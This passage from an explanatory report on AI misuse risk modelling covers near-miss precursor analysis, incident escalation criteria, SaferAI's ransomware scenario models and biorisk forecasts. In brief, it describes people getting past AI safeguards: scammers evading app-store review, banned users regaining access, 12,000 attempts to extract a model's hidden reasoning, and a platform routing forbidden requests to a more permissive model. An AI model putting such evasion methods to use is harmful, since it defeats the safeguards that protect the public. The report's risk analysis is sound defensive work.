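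The accident happened while workers were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The liquid formed a vapour cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. Everyone who died was in or near office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the vent system.

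Most workplace injuries come from simple accidents such as falls, so a low injury rate says little about whether a tower is about to overflow. Other records at Texas City were much more worrying:

- Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 a year to 607 between 2002 and 2004.
- In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid rose above the range of its gauge.
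- The vent system had been involved in eight earlier incidents, and the refinery had investigated only two of them as safety incidents.

If workers drain an overfilled tower in time, nobody gets hurt and the injury rate doesn't change. BP executives considered intervening further at the refinery but decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

Texas City shows that a refinery can have a low injury rate and still be seriously dangerous. Investigators searched the refinery's history after it had exploded, so the case doesn't prove that leaks predict explosions. Testing that would also require leak records from refineries that never had a major explosion. But the leaks and overfilled towers are clearly connected to the disaster, since each was an early step in the same sequence of events.

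Fraud counts could mislead an AI company in the same way. If it halved the number of scams on its service, it might conclude that the service had become safer, even as its controls on dangerous biology were getting weaker.

### Comparing a dating scam with a deadly attack

One way to apply this lesson is to list the conditions behind a minor case and ask which of them a catastrophe would also need. The dating-app operation that Anthropic uncovered in April 2026 is a useful example because Anthropic described it in unusual detail. Its AI personas sent roughly 169,000 messages a day. If a person could write two messages a minute for eight hours, the studio would have needed about 175 people working every day to send that many.

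The table compares the operation with a biological attack that kills more than 50 people.

| Condition | In the dating-app operation | Would the attack share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap scale | AI did the work of a large staff | Yes, for research and planning, though it would need far fewer messages |
| Weak account checks | Resellers supplied a stream of new accounts | Yes, since the users in Anthropic's biological cases also got around its access limits |
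| Innocent-looking requests | The instructions resembled those of a role-playing app | Yes, since the same biology can serve medicine or harm |
| Several AI companies | Each company's model did a different job | Possibly, if one company's model refused to help |
| Materials | Ordinary computers and listings in app stores | No, it would need a dangerous organism or toxin and a way to spread it |
| Physical skill | Paid workers who could make video calls | No, it would need laboratory skill |
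| Motive | Money from users who kept chatting | No, it would need a willingness to kill |

The last three rows list the conditions that made Aum Shinrikyo dangerous or held it back. An analyst could study 10,000 dating scams without learning anything about these conditions.

Even when minor misuse and catastrophe depend on the same condition, it can matter more to one than to the other. Suppose better identity checks stopped 99% of attempts to open a fraudulent account. That could ruin a fraud operation that needs thousands of accounts. But an attacker who needed only one account and tried 100 times would still have about a 63% chance of getting it (1 − 0.99^100). A large fall in fraud would therefore overstate how much the checks had reduced the risk of an attack.

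Some countermeasures would have no effect on the attack. According to Anthropic, the studio's apps had a component that switched on only while an app store was reviewing them, and the apps could hide the page that sent payments to outside processors. If app stores learned to detect these tricks, dating scams might become much rarer, but this wouldn't hinder someone trying to make a pathogen.

The operation also shows how people work around what AI can't do. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) reports that the studio hired real people mainly for video calls. An attacker could try to hire people for laboratory work too, but would have to hide the work's purpose or find people willing to take part in killing.

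### How the nuclear regulator ranks near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a better way to learn from events that did little or no harm, called precursor analysis. For each event at a nuclear power plant, the commission's analysts estimate how likely it was that the remaining barriers would also have failed and the reactor's core would have been damaged. They rank events by that probability, regardless of the harm done.

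An independent committee recommended such analysis in 1978, and the commission set up its programme after the accident at Three Mile Island the following year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the two calculations it uses:

- If something happened that could have started an accident, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that event and any equipment that was broken at the time.
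- If equipment was broken but nothing started an accident, they calculate how much the fault increased the probability of core damage while it lasted.

If both calculations apply, analysts use the higher figure. For a single path to core damage, the first calculation multiplies the probabilities that each remaining barrier fails, as is done for the steps of an attack. If there are several paths, analysts have to combine their probabilities.

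| Probability of core damage | Classification |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1 million | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor, which the commission reports to Congress |

At some plants the lowest threshold is higher for events that could start an accident, so that routine shutdowns don't count. An initial screening removes about 85% of the plants' reports before detailed analysis.

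The events that remain can look trivial. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list for 2024 includes an oil leak from a failed gasket on an emergency diesel generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York. The leak matters because the plant would need that generator if it lost outside power. A scale based on injuries would probably leave the leak out.

### An invented misuse case

Suppose an intruder uses an AI agent to enter the office network of a chemical plant. Staff notice the next day and remove the intruder, who has not stolen or damaged anything. The analyst wants to know how close this came to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, which is California's threshold for harm to people.

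The analyst lists what else would have had to happen for the near miss to become a catastrophe, and estimates the probability of each step given the earlier ones. The list includes the failure of the barrier that worked, because the staff might not have noticed in time.

| Step | Assumed probability |
|---|---|
| The intruder wants to cause physical destruction | 0.05 |
| Staff fail to notice the intruder in time | 0.5 |
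| The intruder gets from the office network to the plant's controls | 0.1 |
| The automatic shutdown system fails or the intruder disables it | 0.02 |
| Operators fail to stop the release of chemicals | 0.2 |
| The release kills or seriously injures more than 50 people | 0.2 |

Multiplying these gives 0.000002, or 1 in 500,000. A $30 million romance fraud would rank far above this intrusion by harm done, but below it by closeness to mass casualties, because the fraud has no realistic path to 50 deaths. The order might change again if the threshold were $1 billion in losses.

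The regulator's other calculation also has a counterpart in misuse. Suppose a company's filter for dangerous biology stops working for 10 days, and nobody is known to have taken advantage of it. Serious attempts to get such help normally occur twice a year, and the fault raises the chance that an attempt leads to mass casualties from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The added probability is

2 × (10 / 365) × (0.0001 − 0.00001) ≈ 0.000005

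or about 1 in 200,000. The broken filter therefore ranks above the intrusion, although it would never appear in a database of misuse.

These results depend heavily on guesses. Doubling all six probabilities for the intrusion would give about 1 in 8,000, and halving them would give about 1 in 32 million. The numbers are therefore more useful for ranking cases than for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and an analyst should check whether the ranking stays the same under reasonable changes to the probabilities. The analyst also can't simply copy the regulator's thresholds, because they refer to reactor damage, not deaths.

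### Why an adversary is harder to model than a machine

Engineers can estimate how often a diesel generator fails to start by testing many generators many times. Misuse analysts have much less data, and the people they study can change their behaviour in response to the barriers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission excludes security-related events from its precursor programme, so even the best-known example of the method includes no numbers for deliberate attacks.

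Attackers can keep trying until something works. Anthropic describes an AI developer that wanted to extract Claude's hidden reasoning to copy its abilities. The developer sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. The vast majority failed, but it then used the ones that worked in a larger operation. If each technique had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the chance that all 12,000 would fail would be about 1 in 160,000. The analyst therefore needs to estimate a barrier's chance of holding against a whole campaign, which may be far lower than its chance of stopping one attempt.

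They also respond to being caught. After Anthropic banned the covert research platform in its biological cases, the platform's developer wrote a test to check that forbidden requests went to a more permissive model and never reached Claude. An analyst who had estimated the strength of Claude's safeguards before this change would have had to start again, because the platform now avoided them.

Barriers are also more likely to fail together in an attack than in an accident. An intruder skilled enough to reach a plant's controls is more likely than an average one to know how to disable the shutdown system. If the chance of disabling it is 2% for intruders in general but 20% for those who reach the controls, using the general figure would make the estimated chance of both barriers failing ten times too low. Accidents can also cause linked failures, such as when a flood disables two generators,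 but an intruder can deliberately target the second generator after disabling the first.

Adaptation can also reduce the danger, since an attacker who meets a strong safeguard may give up or choose a less harmful target. The analyst's estimate should include that possibility. Companies could improve the estimate by paying testers to attack a safeguard for several weeks, recording how long it lasts, and repeating the test whenever a real case reveals a new technique. Testers may be less patient than a determined group, so their results would probably overstate the safeguard's strength.

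### Collecting near misses

Precursor analysis needs reports of events that did no harm, but few organisations collect them for AI. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, although high-risk industries routinely have one. They also found no agreement on what counts as a near miss. If every refused request for help with a weapon counted, there could be more reports than reviewers can read. One solution would be to count only events in which at least one barrier failed, such as when a banned user regained access or a model gave dangerous help before a filter stopped the conversation.

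*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* recommends that governments and industry groups consider letting employees, users and outsiders report near misses. It cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents are similar, a system that accepts only reports of harm would miss most of the available evidence.

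This is a good argument for collecting near misses, but not for treating them all alike. A thousand near misses in dating fraud might not include one that could have led to mass casualties. Reports would be more useful if they stated which barriers failed, which one finally worked, how many attempts the actor made and how quickly the actor returned after a ban. An analyst could then estimate how close each case came to catastrophe.

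### Deciding which cases to escalate

Some cases are too urgent to wait for a full analysis. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. The criteria sort each case into "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer support) or "discard". Three kinds of event lead to immediate escalation even if nobody has been harmed:

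- an AI system helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model
- a developer loses control of a model.

The researchers borrowed this idea from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. The idea is similar to precursor analysis because each of the three events removes an important barrier. For example, someone who steals a model's weights can no longer be stopped by an account ban.

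By contrast, Gomez and colleagues found that most triggers in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require confirmed harm. Under the California law, a developer has to report stolen model weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. The developer may never learn of that harm, because it would happen outside the company's systems. Even if the developer did learn of it, the report would come too late to prevent it.

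The researchers tried their criteria on ten incidents. Five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". One of the alerts involved a platform for AI agents that had exposed its database. The exposure did little harm, but it met the criterion for near misses because it could have done severe or catastrophic harm if someone had exploited it.

Under the criteria, an alleged plot to use ricin, a lethal poison, was classified as "discard", even though the researchers list it as a near miss. Cases are discarded if AI was not a causal factor or if no later criterion applies. That may be reasonable for officials deciding whether to call other governments, but someone studying catastrophe should keep the case because it could show what a would-be poisoner was able to do and which barriers were left.

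Ten cases chosen by the people who wrote the criteria are a weak test. A more convincing test would have other researchers apply the criteria to a large random sample of cases and count how many dangerous ones the criteria missed.

### Why companies may not report

Companies have little to gain from reporting a near miss. No victim is demanding an explanation, and the report could help a competitor, draw a regulator's attention or be used in a lawsuit. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* finds that people and companies often don't report incidents because they are unsure of the law and fear liability. In one survey it cites, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

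Aviation has largely solved the problem of getting people to report safety incidents. NASA removes the names from the voluntary reports it collects, and the aviation regulator mostly can't use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. But only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined a similar NASA-run system, so legal protection may not be enough. AI developers seem more like the railways, because they compete fiercely and already share little about their models.

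A detailed account of how someone got past a safeguard could help the next attacker, which isn't a problem with reports of pilots' mistakes. A government body could keep the details secret and publish only its rankings, but then outsiders couldn't check its estimates.

Even if companies promise to report incidents, their employees may not tell them what happened. According to the Chemical Safety Board, a business plan at the Texas City refinery contained the warning that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". Bonuses can have a similar effect. The share of process-safety tasks that the refinery closed fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and a manager noted that it had fallen since 2003, when the refinery stopped counting it towards bonuses. An AI company that rewarded staff for having few near misses could expect fewer reports, whether or not its safeguards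 had improved.

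## Building a scenario model from the factors

An analyst can rank near misses to see which cases deserve attention, but the ranking does not show how much harm to expect over a year. To estimate that, the analyst builds a scenario model by assigning a number to each factor and combining the numbers. A model usually covers one type of attack by one type of attacker.

### Four factors multiplied together

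For misuse, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply four factors:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × harm per success

Anterola and colleagues used a single figure for the number of attempts. Splitting it into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes helps because AI can affect the two for different reasons. Easier attacks may attract new criminals, while faster attacks let existing criminals attack more often.

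Suppose 100 gangs each attempt 2 attacks a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success does $10 million of harm. The expected harm is 100 × 2 × 0.01 × $10 million = $20 million a year. If AI increases each factor as in the table, the expected harm rises to $144 million a year.

| Factor | Without AI | Multiplier | With AI | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 100 | 1.5 | 150 | 21% |
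| Attempts per actor | 2 | 2 | 4 | 35% |
| Probability of success | 1% | 2 | 2% | 35% |
| Harm per success | $10 million | 1.2 | $12 million | 9% |
| Expected yearly harm | $20 million | 7.2 | $144 million | 100% |

(The shares compare the logarithms of the multipliers, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition.)

The harm rises more than sevenfold, even though none of the factors more than doubles. An analyst who looked at each factor alone might have called every change modest.

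Expected harm is an average, so it doesn't show how much harm a single attack could do. In this example, about 12 attacks succeed each year, and each causes $12 million of harm. A single attack causing $14.4 billion of harm once every hundred years would give the same annual average, but only that attack would cross California's threshold of $1 billion. A model of catastrophe should therefore also give the probability that harm exceeds a stated threshold.

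### Splitting success into steps

The probability of success is usually the hardest factor to estimate directly, so analysts split it into steps. Suppose an attack has five steps, with chances of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The chance of completing all five is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.036

or 3.6%. If AI adds 0.1 to one of the 0.9 steps, the attack's chance rises to 4.1%. Adding 0.1 to the third step gives 4.4%, and adding it to the last step gives 7.3%, twice the original figure. Even an AI that made the first four steps certain would only raise the total to 10%. The last step is the bottleneck, which Google's researchers identified by cost and Murray and colleagues identify by probability.

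Defenders have more freedom because halving any of the five chances halves the overall chance. They can choose whichever step takes the fewest resources to make harder, even if attackers find that step easy.

The chance of success used for each step must be the chance for attackers who have completed the earlier steps, because averages over all attackers can mislead. Suppose a fifth of attackers are skilled, with a 0.9 chance at the third step and 0.5 at the fifth, while everyone else has chances of 0.4 and 0. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.05. But only skilled attackers can complete the fifth step, so the share of all attackers who complete both steps is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09. The attack's true chance of success is therefore 6.6%, nearly twice the estimate.

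The four main factors can depend on each other too. If attacks succeed more often, more criminals may try them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out this link.

They also discuss how finely to split an attack. Experts can estimate narrow steps more easily, and narrow steps show where AI helps. But experts may picture different versions of each step, and then the combined estimate may not describe any attack that could really happen. Unnecessary steps also lower the combined estimate. Adding three, each with a 0.9 chance of success, would lower it by 27%.

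### How SaferAI built nine cyber models

In December 2025, SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, applied this method to hacking. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes nine models. Their attackers range from an amateur who redirects company invoices to a state agency that steals missile designs. Other models cover data theft, the sale of stolen logins, ransomware and sabotage of power companies.

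The researchers chose these nine from hundreds of possible combinations of attacker, target and method. They favoured common, realistic attacks and included only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. A finding that AI increases the harm in most of the nine is therefore less informative than it would be for a random selection of attacks.

For each scenario, Murray and colleagues first estimated a baseline, the yearly harm if attackers got no real benefit from AI. They used police and government reports, security companies' data and accounts of past attacks, mostly from the two or three years before attackers widely adopted AI. A security expert reviewed each baseline. To test this kind of review, they secretly changed 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three.

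The researchers then linked the factors to what AI can do, using scores on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws. The researchers ranked the problems by difficulty. For a given problem, they asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to complete a particular step with an AI that could reliably solve that problem but none harder.

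Murray and colleagues considered using AI incident reports instead of benchmarks, but concluded that the reports were too scarce for robust statistics and might be a poor guide to newer models. Benchmarks are cheap to run on each new model, but neither of the two they used measures social engineering (tricking people into giving access) or ransom negotiation. The researchers still had to use one of them for the ransom step.

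Nine of the 43 invited security experts agreed to take part in a Delphi study, a method for collecting expert estimates in rounds. Each expert first worked alone, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons at an online workshop and made new estimates privately. One scenario required about 50 estimates from each person, so the experts covered only ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies.

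For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to stand in for five different specialists, such as a malware engineer and a threat analyst. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

Finally, they combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. For example, arrows run from the benchmark score to the chance of breaking in and to the number of attackers. A computer then drew a random value for each factor from the experts' ranges and multiplied the values, repeating this many times (Monte Carlo sampling). In each round it took all the values from one expert, so it never combined one expert's optimistic estimate for break-ins with another's pessimistic estimate for damage.

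Sampling matters because most of the ranges are lopsided. In the ransomware scenario, the most likely number of gangs is 10, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. If 1 and 40 were absolute limits, the average under the type of distribution SaferAI used would be (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5 gangs. Multiplying only the most likely values would therefore underestimate the expected harm.

### Records and guesses in the ransomware model

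SaferAI published the full baseline for ransomware attacks on companies with revenues of $10 million to $50 million. A simple multiplication gives

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The calculation behind each number combines records with judgement. For example, the researchers started with about 700 ransomware "affiliates", groups that rent their malware from larger gangs. They assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person groups, that 40% of those attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those broke in through software flaws. That leaves about 9 groups, which they rounded to 10.

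Some of these percentages come from surveys, but the sources conflict. Several reports found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, though some of those cases may not have involved encryption. Using 90% instead of 40% would roughly double the number of gangs to 21.

The number of attempts is even less certain, because criminals and victims seldom publicise attacks that fail. The researchers estimated it in three ways. They got 150 attempts a year from the gang's working hours, 350 from the number of successful attacks per person, and 400 from a guess at how often a gang must get paid to stay motivated. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. The figure of 350 assumed that 10% of attempts succeed, but the finished model uses 6.4%, which would have raised that figure to about 550, above the top of the range.

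The 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, from breaking in (60%) to encrypting the data (80%). The least likely step is running malicious code on the victim's machines, at 50%, with a range of 20% to 90%.

| Input | Mainly from records | Mainly from judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | Membership of one large ransomware operation, and surveys of how attackers break in | Membership of other operations, and the share that are ten-person groups |
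| Attempts per gang | Successful attacks by convicted criminals | Failed attacks, and hours of work per attack |
| Probability of success | Surveys of companies' defences | The chance of completing each step |
| Harm per success | Surveys of ransoms and recovery costs | How to reconcile surveys that disagree |
| Effect of AI | Benchmark scores | What a score means for a real attack |

Past ransomware attacks shaped the baseline, and experts or language models judged how AI would change it, so almost none of these inputs is a count of AI misuse. Records of AI misuse had more influence on the choice of scenarios, because the researchers started from the attack types in Google's study of how people had tried to use AI for hacking.

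The researchers also compared their result with an independent total. If every ransomware affiliate earned as much per person as the modelled gangs, ransom payments worldwide would total about $600 million a year. A company that tracks cryptocurrency payments had reported $813 million for 2024. The two totals are similar in scale, which is reassuring, but the comparison covers only ransoms, which make up about a fifth of the harm in the model. It also relies on the researchers' own guess that there are 3,000 affiliates.

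### Results and disagreements

In the models, the best AI of October 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for amateur phishing. In the same models, an AI able to solve every benchmark problem would do considerably more harm.

Estimated harm fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The stand-in experts reasoned that the AI of the time would hinder skilled attackers more than help them. But part of the fall probably comes from the method, because the language model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the average.

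The factor that contributed most, out of the four, varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per actor. The researchers measured each factor's share with logarithms, as in the table for the invented gangs. The models also didn't show that AI consistently helps unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse. The Anthropic cases left this question open too, but the models aren't independent evidence on it, because most of their estimates of AI's effect came from a language model.

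The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs and the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement over quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly a matter of arithmetic, since a probability can't exceed 1 and a number of gangs has no such ceiling. But the experts also had different theories about what holds criminals back:

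- On the number of gangs, some experts thought that getting accepted by a ransomware operation was harder than learning the technical skills. (One operation asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin.) Others expected newcomers to work alone using leaked code.
- On attempts per gang, the optimists about defence argued that criminals would avoid attracting the police. The others pointed out that AI could take over the slowest technical work.
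- Among the steps of an attack, getting the victim to pay caused some of the widest disagreement. Some experts thought AI would make criminals more persuasive, and others thought that company policy and professional negotiators would matter more.

Better records could help settle these disagreements. If police seized a gang's messages, for example, investigators could see whether the gang turned away applicants with AI skills but no criminal contacts.

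Comparing the human experts' estimates with the language model's is the best check on the other eight scenarios. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, and the experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was in places more than ten times the model's. If the model's estimates for the other eight scenarios are similarly low, the published increases for them may be much too small. The experts could also be wrong, since nobody has measured the true increase.

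SaferAI's researchers advise against basing decisions on the models' exact numbers. They consider the models more useful for comparing risks and finding disagreements. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders don't adapt.

An analyst could add safeguards to the model, but should apply them only to the harm that AI adds. In the invented example, AI raises the expected harm from $20 million to $144 million. If safeguards prevented half of that increase, the expected harm would be $20 million + 0.5 × $124 million = $82 million. Halving all $144 million would wrongly assume that AI safeguards also prevent attacks made without AI.

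The results describe the AI of 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. SaferAI thinks its reliance on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation, and is working to add other evidence, including incident trackers and more realistic hacking tests. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by other researchers, also uses Bayesian networks, aiming to improve decisions about how much risk to accept.

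### Expert forecasts of a biological attack

Biology has no record comparable to the thousands of ransomware cases behind SaferAI's baseline, so researchers have asked experts to forecast the outcome directly. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records of predicting world events to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

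The median expert put the yearly chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models gained several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving. The virology condition was realistic, because o3 had already outscored most individual virologists on such questions.

The experts' median estimate fell to about 0.4% when they assumed mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and strong protections on AI models. Taken at face value, the medians imply that these safeguards would remove more than nine-tenths of the added risk. Screening could help even if an attacker got around the AI model's protections, because they might still need to order DNA.

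These forecasts are harder to examine than SaferAI's estimates because each gives a single number for the whole outcome. A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% could mean that the experts expected five times as many people to try, or the same number of people to try but succeed five times as often. Readers can't tell which, and the two possibilities call for different policies.

Waiting to see whether the forecasts come true won't help much either. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be 97% if the yearly chance were 0.3%, and 86% if it were 1.5%, so ten years without one would be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

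Forecasters' accuracy on related questions is easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports what forecasters expected from the 2025 trial that put novices in a laboratory. The superforecasters, people whose past predictions have been unusually accurate, did better than the specialists in biosecurity or virology. This is a reason to include skilled forecasters alongside specialists in such a study, although predicting a trial differs from predicting an attack.

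After seeing the trial's results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028, and their views moved closer together. They also estimated how different results would change their forecasts. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, they would expect an outbreak to be twice as likely.

This smaller change makes sense if novices account for only part of the risk. If a quarter of the risk came from novices, and AI multiplied that quarter by five without affecting the rest, the total risk would double (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2). The forecasters may also have doubted that success in a supervised laboratory carries over to a real attack.

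### Scenarios with no baseline

Multiplying a baseline doesn't work for an attack nobody has tried. If the recorded number of attempts is zero, the expected harm stays at zero however much AI improves. SaferAI's researchers recognise this problem, which is especially serious for catastrophic misuse.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a scenario model to include attacks that have never happened. It divides catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. One team would write detailed scenarios, and insurance underwriters would estimate each scenario's probability and cost. Decision-makers would then combine the results. Repeating the process would gradually move events from the unimagined group to the imagined one.

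The calculation has the same structure as the four-factor formula. The analyst multiplies the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the probability of success to get the number of harmful events a year, then multiplies that by the average loss. Suppose an analyst expects $20 million of yearly harm from attacks like those on record. Underwriters then estimate that a hypothetical attack on a payment system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion. This scenario adds $50 million to the expected yearly harm, more than all the recorded kinds of attack combined.

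The proposal builds on an exercise under a US programme for terrorism insurance, in which insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. The instructions gave the street corner, time of day and wind direction, so insurers could work out which of their customers' buildings and workers would be affected.

But the exercise required insurers to estimate the losses from the attack, not its probability. It is therefore good evidence that insurers can price an imagined disaster, but much weaker evidence that they can judge how likely it is. An underwriter estimating the chance of an AI-assisted attack would have the same shortage of data as SaferAI's experts. Insured losses also exclude much of the harm, including many deaths and the damage to people without insurance.

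Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent of each other. This is sensible because every detail added to a scenario makes it less probable but may make it easier to believe. They also want the stories to explain what causes each event and what could limit the damage, which would help an underwriter judge each step.

Stories can also overlap. If three writers describe slightly different attacks on the same power grid, adding the three probabilities could count much of the risk three times, so the scenario team would need to group similar stories before anyone calculates a total. The total could still be far too low, because it would leave out events nobody has imagined.

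### Updating one number with new records

A model is most useful if analysts revise it as new cases come in. To revise the 6.4% chance that a ransomware attempt succeeds, an analyst can choose how many past attempts the estimate should count as. If it counts as 50 attempts, it represents 3.2 successes.

Suppose an insurer then supplies records of 100 new attempts in which the attackers used AI, and 12 of them succeeded. The updated estimate is

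(3.2 + 12) / (50 + 100) ≈ 10.1%

With the other factors unchanged, the expected harm in SaferAI's simple calculation would rise from $102 million to about $162 million. The result depends on how much the analyst trusted the original figure. If the analyst had given that figure the weight of 500 attempts, the new estimate would be only 7.3%.

Before making this update, the analyst should check which attempts the insurer hears about. Companies claim for successful attacks but may never report failed ones. Suppose the insurer's records include half of the successes and a tenth of the failures. The 12 recorded successes would represent 24 real ones, and the 88 recorded failures would represent 880. The real success rate would be 24 out of 904, or 2.7%, so the analyst should lower the estimate, even though using the recorded rate of 12% would have raised it.

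The new records must also measure the same thing as the number in the model. For example, the AI agents that attacked more than 1,200 websites succeeded roughly once in 12 attempts, or about 8% of the time. SaferAI's model gives a 60% chance of breaking in, but only after the gang has found a target with a suitable flaw. An analyst who replaced 60% with 8% would make the attack look far too difficult.

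A rise in successful attacks doesn't by itself show which factor changed. If successes doubled and the analyst therefore doubled the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the success rate, the model's estimate of expected harm would rise eightfold. To tell which factor changed, the analyst needs records that also include failed attempts and identify repeat attackers.

Total losses provide a separate test of a scenario model. Murray and colleagues suggest that if the model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but consistently measured yearly losses show no change, analysts should review its estimates and structure. They would also need to check whether defences had improved, because better defences could have offset a real increase in attackers' abilities.

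## Extrapolating to harms larger than any on record

Ransomware attacks keep happening, so analysts can use new records to improve a model of ransomware. To model a catastrophe, they have to extrapolate from smaller harms, weaker AI models and the actors who got caught.

### What four quiet years rule out

None of the misuse cases described so far crossed California's threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. About four years have passed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Four years without such an attack don't mean that the yearly rate is zero. If attacks happen independently at a steady rate of r a year, the chance of none in t years is e^(−rt). That chance falls to 5% when rt is about 3, so the highest rate compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is

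r ≈ 3 / t = 3 / 4 = 0.75 attacks a year

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a limit and not a best guess, and the true rate could be far lower.

| True rate of attacks above California's threshold | Chance of none in four years |
|---|---|
| 1 a year | 2% |
| 1 every 2 years | 14% |
| 1 every 10 years | 67% |
| 1 every 100 years | 96% |

The record is good evidence against a rate of one attack a year, but it hardly helps distinguish one attack a decade from one a century. It would take 300 years without an attack to bring the upper limit on the yearly rate down to 1%.

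Counting attempts instead of years gives the same limit. Suppose people made a million serious attempts at misuse each year, or 4 million in all, and none caused a catastrophe. The limit is then 0.75 catastrophes per million attempts, which is again 0.75 a year.

Drug regulators have the same problem when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, says that regulators' guidance recommends the rule of three over rates calculated from voluntary reports. Those reports have much the same gaps as AI incident databases. The guide also warns that the rule can make a side effect nobody has observed look more common than it is. Quoting 0.75 a year as "the risk" of an AI catastrophe is misleading in the same way.

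*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, for any count of zero, how thoroughly researchers looked and how many patients they followed for how long. An attack that killed 50 people would be hard to miss, but investigators might not realise that the attacker had used AI. If they would have recognised AI's role in only half of such attacks, the four years of records provide only as much evidence as two years of perfect detection, and the upper limit rises to 1.5 attacks a year.

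### How heavy tails magnify small errors

An analyst can also try to use the smaller cases. Many kinds of harm roughly follow a power law, in which the share of events at least as large as x is

(smallest size counted / x)^a

where a is the tail exponent. With an exponent of 1.0, events ten times larger are ten times rarer. With an exponent of 1.4 they are about 25 times rarer.

Suppose an analyst counts frauds of $10,000 or more and wants to know how often one reaches $1 billion, which is 100,000 times larger. An exponent of 1.0 gives 1 in 100,000, and an exponent of 1.4 gives 1 in 10 million. If there were 100,000 such frauds a year, the analyst would expect a billion-dollar fraud once a year with an exponent of 1.0 and once a century with 1.4. But the expected number of frauds reaching $100,000 is only 2.5 times higher with the first exponent than with the second, so it is hard to tell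 from ordinary cases which exponent is right.

Estimating the exponent precisely takes many cases. Its standard error is about a/√n, where a is the exponent and n is the number of cases. If 50 cases give an estimate of 1.2, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.87 to 1.53, and the chance that a fraud reaches $1 billion is about 2,000 times higher at the low end than at the high end. Reducing that to a tenfold difference would take about 550 cases, all drawn from the same power law.

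Terrorism has much better records. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked how likely it was that at least one attack between 1968 and 2007 would kill as many people as the September 11 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 in their data. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide but left out September 11 itself, so the largest remaining attack was a set of truck bombings in Iraq that killed about 500 people.

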